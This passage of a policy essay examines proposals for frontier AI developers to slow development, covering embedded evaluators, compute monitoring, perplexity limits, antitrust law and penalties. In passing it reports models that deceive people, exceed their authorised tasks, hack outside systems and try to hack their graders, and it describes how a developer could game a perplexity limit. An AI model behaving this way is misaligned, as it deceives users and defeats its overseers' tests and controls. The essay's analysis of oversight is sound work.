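The only step involving China came from the US and Chinese governments. During Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay.

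If an AI system caused damage across borders, a hotline could help prevent retaliation by letting one government tell the other that an attack on its networks was an accident. Direct contact between Warsaw and Berlin helped in a similar way during the Danzig dispute of 1935.

But a hotline does not limit what either country builds, and a government that receives a report cannot know what the other has left out. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for more than two decades. Within days of the visit, Trump refused to work more closely with China on AI safety, so at least in the short term he did not treat the hotline as the beginning of wider cooperation.

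### The proposals of November

In his second essay, Amodei turned from voluntary coordination towards law. He outlined five elements for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. In January he had agreed that it would be better if every developer paused, and had objected mainly that nobody could enforce it. The new position is firmer, because two of his three reasons would still apply if a pause were enforceable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible,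 though nobody outside the company could tell when that condition had been met.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

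The proposals did not specify a first limit or who would enforce it. Other developers therefore could not tell whether the agreement would stop them next month or years later, and it is easy to support a limit that might never apply. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disputed that choice on 4 December while offering to collaborate. At that point the two companies had not agreed on what to measure, let alone the limit itself.

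### What the developers did after September

OpenAI's most visible act of restraint became public the day before the accord. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

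OpenAI showed restraint in practice by giving up a planned product launch, but a promise to rivals may not have been the cause. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or gets into other people's systems, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The delay was short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models. That would matter more than a late release because it would slow work inside the company. But a rival has only OpenAI's word for how long the pause lasted and which models it covered. Several of the year's incidents happened during tests, so the company may have needed to stop evaluating models to make its test environments secure. A pause for that reason would be sensible, but it would be little evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down for longer to keep an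 agreement.

OpenAI's commercial plans did not suggest a slowdown. On the day of the accord, Altman presented new products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more capable and more independent. Basu reports that during his speech, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

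Google moved fastest in public. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Google had signed the accord almost exactly seven weeks before that release. The releases did not break the accord, which allows a company to release as many models as it likes. They also did not contradict what Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January, since he favoured a pause that every competitor joined.

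Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third. The top two public models still came from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) and OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra), the two companies whose leaders had argued most openly for slowing down.

### What releases can reveal

A release proves that a company had a model with at least those abilities by that date, but not when it finished training the model or what it has trained since. Google's four releases in seven weeks could mean that it was training models very quickly, but they could also be different versions of work it had finished earlier, or the result of a decision to stop holding models back. A long gap is just as hard to interpret, because a company may be training more slowly, testing more carefully or keeping its best models to itself.

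OpenAI had built and tested GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, and most people learned about its problems only because the company cancelled the release. If OpenAI had never planned to sell the model, outsiders might not have known it existed.

This matters especially for Amodei's first concern. AI speeds up the development of more AI when a company's own researchers use it, so a developer could stop releasing models altogether and still accelerate. Fewer releases might even make a race more dangerous, since rivals would know less about how far ahead the developer was and might assume its lead was large.

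It is easier to disprove a company's claim of restraint from its model releases than to confirm it. If a company said it had slowed down for a year but its new models kept improving at the old rate throughout the following year, people would have good reason to doubt the claim. That evidence would come too late to help a rival that had kept its own promise.

### The developers outside the proposals

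Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not the accord, which has six signatories. No Chinese company signed the accord either. China's developers include Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with publicly available weights on an Artificial Analysis index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

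Developers outside the accord may still take precautions. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). No agreement with American companies required Moonshot to do this. The measure addresses only one kind of misuse, however, and does not commit the company to slowing down.

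Amodei leaves the Chinese companies to his third step, in which governments would negotiate. He wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while also "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on what technology China can buy. China would have to accept a slower pace while its rival continued to limit its computing power. It might still agree if it thought the danger was great enough, but it would be accepting its position behind the United States.

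Others want to start with the international agreement. Team Human, a public campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, demands an agreement between countries to slow AI down. Such an agreement would cover the developers that the accord leaves out, but it would require the cooperation between governments that Trump has rejected.

### Whether slowing down would favour the leaders

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but it also supports the suspicion that the leading companies are proposing a slowdown because it would keep them ahead.

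Whether it would do so depends on the kind of limit. Suppose that capability could be measured in points, that a leader has 100 and a follower has 80, and that both gain 10 points a month. The follower is then two months behind. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the proposals could work:

| Rule | What happens to the two-month lead |
|---|---|
| No limit | It stays at two months |
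| Both may gain only 5 points a month | It grows to four months |
| Only the leader is limited to 5 points a month | The follower catches up in four months |
| Neither may pass 110 points | The leader stops after one month, and the follower catches up two months later |

A speed limit of the kind Amodei wants would favour the leader if everyone obeyed it, because the follower would take longer to cover the same distance. If the follower stayed outside the agreement, the leader would lose its entire lead. That explains why a leading American company might want both a speed limit for its domestic competitors and strict export controls on China.

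OpenAI's proposal is closer to the last row. A ceiling would stop the leader first, so the proposal is harder to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. But OpenAI would let a developer pass each limit once it had shown adequate safeguards. Large companies with many safety researchers would probably show this sooner than small ones, and might also help decide what counted as adequate. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules written to suit the company.

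A promise can have value even if it serves its maker. Companies are more likely to keep an agreement that doesn't hurt them, and a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would remove one reason to refuse it. The public also benefits from a lower risk of disaster, whatever the companies' motives. But self-interest becomes a problem when circumstances change. Germany kept the peace with Poland while that was useful, and a developer that supports pacing because it is ahead may lose interest once it falls behind.

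The best argument for starting with these statements is that they may make later steps easier. The accord's regular meetings let the companies work out common standards, and outside auditors could find problems that the companies would have missed. Employees and recruits can also hold a company to its public statements. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that other companies soon become much more interested in that practice.

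Developers kept the earlier White House and Seoul commitments unevenly, which gives some reason to doubt their proposals to slow down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, a slowdown that visibly let a rival overtake Anthropic would be much more persuasive than another essay.

Slowing down may also become harder. In its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic laid out a path to a value of more than 2 trillion dollars and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors at a value of about 1.4 trillion. People who buy shares at such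 prices expect rapid growth. If the companies raise this money before they agree on limits, their leaders will have more investors to answer to when a limit slows that growth.

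## How a breach could be detected and punished

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its promise, and enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks it. Poland mainly lacked a means of enforcement. Germany rearmed openly from 1935, and Hitler renounced the declaration in a public speech. Inspectors might have discovered the secret order to prepare the invasion, but they could not have imposed a penalty heavy enough to deter it.

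The AI developers' pledges include neither verification nor penalties. A military attaché could estimate the size of the German army, but a developer can train a model for months without its rivals knowing. No developer has publicly agreed to accept a penalty if it goes faster than it promised. Verification is more urgent, because a breach must be noticed before anyone can punish it, and a long delay before discovery makes cheating more attractive.

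### What embedded evaluators can see and do

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess a company's finished models and its training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that by 15 October the company had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consulting firm Accenture.

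METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove confidential information first. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because knowing how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But because of the redactions, OpenAI and Google can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR.

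Through METR's access, outsiders have already learned something they could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of the test for whether Anthropic's remaining duties to delay apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models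 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Evaluators with this role can embarrass a company, but Amodei's description of their work includes no power to halt a training run or block a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

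Another weak point is that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has also been Anthropic's commercial partner since 2025, so it could lose more than the evaluation contract.

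Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The two have similar access but different powers. An American bank can't refuse entry to its federal examiners, choose them or dismiss them, and it has to pay its regulator's fees whatever the findings. The regulator can remove a bank's executives, order it to stop a practice and, in the worst case, have it closed. METR has one advantage in that it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners must keep most of theirs secret.

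Even a supervisor with strong powers achieves little if it hesitates to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen some of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to get them fixed.

Evaluators also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make precise claims about safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may just have learned to do well on the tests. Her objection is strongest against promises that a model will be safe, because promises about conduct are easier to verify. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they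 had slowed part of their training after the summer's incidents, and an evaluator with access to the training records could confirm such a claim within days.

Altman and Brockman wrote in a November essay that OpenAI's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay named no outside verifier. Rivals would need evaluators inside OpenAI as well as inside Anthropic to rely on such a pause.

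### Monitoring computing power

Data centres are harder to hide than training records. A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the construction, grid operators know about the power connections, and a handful of companies make nearly all the chips. A government could therefore roughly track who is able to train a frontier model, even without the developers' help.

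Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method for checking large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. If a developer had left a large run out of its records, some of the snapshots would not match any recorded training. The scheme also requires a register of chips, since a developer could otherwise train on ones the inspectors didn't know about.

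This kind of monitoring has three main blind spots. Developers use the same chips to train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers, looks a lot like ordinary use because the model spends much of its time producing answers. A company could also spread its work over many smaller sites or use smuggled chips.

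The third problem is that better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, and an inspector who only counted chips would miss the improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that obeyed a fixed limit on computing power for two years could then train a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

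### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposed measure applies to the model instead of the chips. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that the developer kept out of training.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, and the model did as well as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

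Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many skills of modern AI mostly draw on this one process, so a measure of it can show how fast the whole field is advancing. He published OpenAI's scores on 22 November, although competitors can see from them where the company stands. He proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has stayed useful while many other tests have become obsolete.

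GPT-3.5's loss on a private sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

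A limit therefore has to account for speed. A developer at 0.76 that agreed to stop at 0.70 would have taken almost three years to reach that limit at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, describes them.

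The first is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with the models' scores on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
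| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but scored well below o3. Mowshowitz similarly points out that OpenAI's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without coming close to a serious breach.

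Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number by changing its training data or the format of the test. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The summer's incidents give some support to this worry, since some of the agents tried to hack the system grading them.

A perplexity limit would slow progress by an uncertain amount. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52 per cent of the speed of the best open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to them, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort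 into everything else.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company might cheat a limit that forbids low perplexity by building a strong model that scores badly. In the paper's extreme example, a developer trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it can still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

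Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that then broke the agreement could catch up very quickly, as the follower does in Gan's model of a pause. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and developers could improve a crude standard later.

Comparing companies is a more practical problem. Each measures its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only how quickly the losses fall, according to Kaplan. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test. That party would need access to each company's raw pretrained models, including those it never releases, so a perplexity limit would still depend on evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan also wants such evaluators, along with measures of how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding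 up AI research.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

International law allowed Germany and Poland to promise each other restraint, but competition law may forbid rival companies to do the same. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause would look much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

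Safety may be no defence even if judges weigh the benefits. An engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

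Regulators have seen companies agree to slow down a technology before. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers say they would be delaying a more dangerous product rather than a safer one, but an official reading the agreement might struggle to tell the difference.

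Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control" technical development. An agreement can qualify for an exception if it brings improvements whose benefits consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. AI developers could argue that a safer product is such an improvement, but they would have to prove it. If they failed, the Commission could fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. An exemption from the US Congress would not protect them in Europe.

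Amodei wrote in September that developers would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety, and that government mediation would help. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

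The complaint contains no internal documents, and public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement to carry it out. Google's rapid releases that autumn also seem inconsistent with a pact to slow down. But the case makes it harder for the companies to reassure each other, because showing that they had made a commitment would weaken their legal defence.

### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

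Senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' requests, calling them "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

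Critics of large companies agree with him on this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

The objection is persuasive against a broad exemption, because companies that could lawfully discuss how fast to develop their products could also share release dates and research plans, and might settle on a pace that suited them all. It is less persuasive against a narrow permission to agree on tests, with a public record and a government official present. The companies and their critics disagree about which of these the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes the industry as asking Congress and regulators for a broad one.

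Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted government guidance. One of them noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

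### An agreement with less legal risk

The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise each other. A company that decides alone to pause does not break section 1, which applies only to agreements. A formal pact to pause carries the most risk. Felstead discusses an intermediate design in which each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and decides when work must stop.

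A cautious version might work as follows:

1. An independent standards body, with members from outside the industry, defines the dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards that each requires.
2. Each developer separately publishes a rule that it will stop work on a model that fails and continue once its safeguards pass.
3. Each signs its own contract with the auditor, who publishes whether the developer is following its rule but gives rivals no release dates, prices or research plans.
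4. Before they start, the developers ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge the arrangement.

Some risk would remain, because judges can infer an agreement between rivals from separate contracts with the same party if each rival signed on the understanding that the others would too. A business review letter also does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

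The design would also be weaker as a promise. In the scheme Felstead describes, if one developer's model fails a test, the others stop work on similar models too. That link would reassure a company that its rivals won't use its pause to overtake it, but it also makes the arrangement look like a limit on output. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause work and also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. Without the link, each developer would have to rely on its rivals' published rules and the auditor's reports. That might be enough if they all wanted to hold back and mainly needed reassurance, but not if one wanted to race.

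He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires every developer to stop when its models cross certain thresholds, because companies that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring with their competitors.

### Penalties for breaking a pledge

A developer that broke a pledge today could face several penalties, most of which were not designed to enforce pledges. The table includes two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The times are rough estimates.

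| Penalty | Who can act | How fast | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to reputation | Customers, investors and recruits | Days after the breach becomes public | Any company that needs their trust |
| Staff departures | Employees | Days or weeks | Their own employer |
| Breach of contract | The other party | Weeks for an emergency court order, years for damages | Only companies that signed |
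| Consumer-protection law | The FTC, state attorneys general and some private plaintiffs | Usually years | Companies that do business in the United States |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Months or years | Large frontier developers |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general, from January 2027 | Months or years | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Months or years | Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU |
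| A federal law of the kind Amodei wants | Whoever Congress chooses | Not before Congress passes it | Potentially every developer that operates in the United States |

Damage to a company's reputation is the fastest punishment but seems weak. Anthropic drew loud criticism when it dropped its promise to pause, yet its planned share sale suggests that the loss of trust was not ruinous. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract recruits, breaking a promise should make recruiting harder, but mostly after the company had gained its lead.

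Employees can put much more pressure on a company if they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they used that pressure to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to restrain the company. Individual departures have done less. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", but OpenAI kept releasing models. Employees who own shares also lose money if their company falls behind, so they may be reluctant to punish it for racing.

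A company can make its promise enforceable by putting it in a contract, but a public statement is rarely a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and a company that may change its policy whenever it likes has promised very little. A developer could instead sign a contract with a large customer, an investor or the government, perhaps agreeing to pay a fixed sum if an auditor found that it had broken its pledge. American courts enforce such sums only if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm, not a punishment, and the harm from a few months of racing is very hard to estimate. A contract between rivals would have fewer of these problems but would bring back the antitrust risk.

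Consumer-protection law can apply to public statements even when there is no contract. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. The process can be slow. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking such promises in 2011, but the settlement carried no fine, and Facebook paid $5 billion only after a second case, in 2019, for violating that settlement. The law is also much better suited to a secret breach than to an open change of policy, because a company is deceiving people if it says it has paused but is still training, and probably isn't if it announces that it will no longer pause.

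On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and other nonprofits tried to use this kind of law to stop development altogether. They sued in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division as defendants, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their complaint cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

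California law lets a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice, so the suit could in principle achieve more than a fine. The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend staff time countering a harmful practice. A judge may still hesitate to halt an industry under a general law that does not mention AI. Consumers sued four companies in September for allegedly slowing down together, and all four are now also defendants in this suit, which accuses them of refusing to stop.

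### Duties that already exist in law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to giving a developer's own promises legal force. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

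SB 53 punishes a developer for secretly breaking its framework, but the developer can still weaken the framework openly if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can also leave their boldest promises out of the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises to delay, as voluntary. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would risk a penalty if it lied about whether it was following the voluntary policy.

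The RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The fines in both states are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of paying a $1 million fine, the fine will deter only breaches worth less than $200,000.

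The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue, or 15 million euros if that is more. For a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars, the maximum would be 1.5 billion dollars. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But these duties concern the risks of models on the European market, so a developer could meet all of them and still break a promise to its rivals to go slowly.

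### The five principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposed that a federal law should include five elements:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of frontier development more generally

The first two would extend duties that some states and the EU already impose. The third would fix one of the main weaknesses of Anthropic's arrangement with METR if the law stopped a company from dismissing its evaluators or choosing only friendly ones. The last two would be new and would turn a promise between rivals into a duty to the state, which would remove most of the antitrust problem.

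Amodei wants the new law to leave other penalties in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks people harmed by AI should still be able to sue a company that failed to take reasonable care, even if it obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points. Such lawsuits can compensate victims of an accident, but they are a poor remedy for a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

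Legislation would also take the longest to set up. Trump opposes new rules, and Congress would have to limit how fast developers advance AI while Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about how to measure that speed. Once established, an agency with inspectors and the power to stop a training run could act within days, much faster than a court.

Even then, Congress could do little about a Chinese company that trains its models in China. Amodei proposes restricting what such companies can buy. One bill he supports, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to build location verification into the advanced chips they sell abroad. The American government could then learn that a chip had gone to a forbidden buyer, but not what the buyer was training on it.
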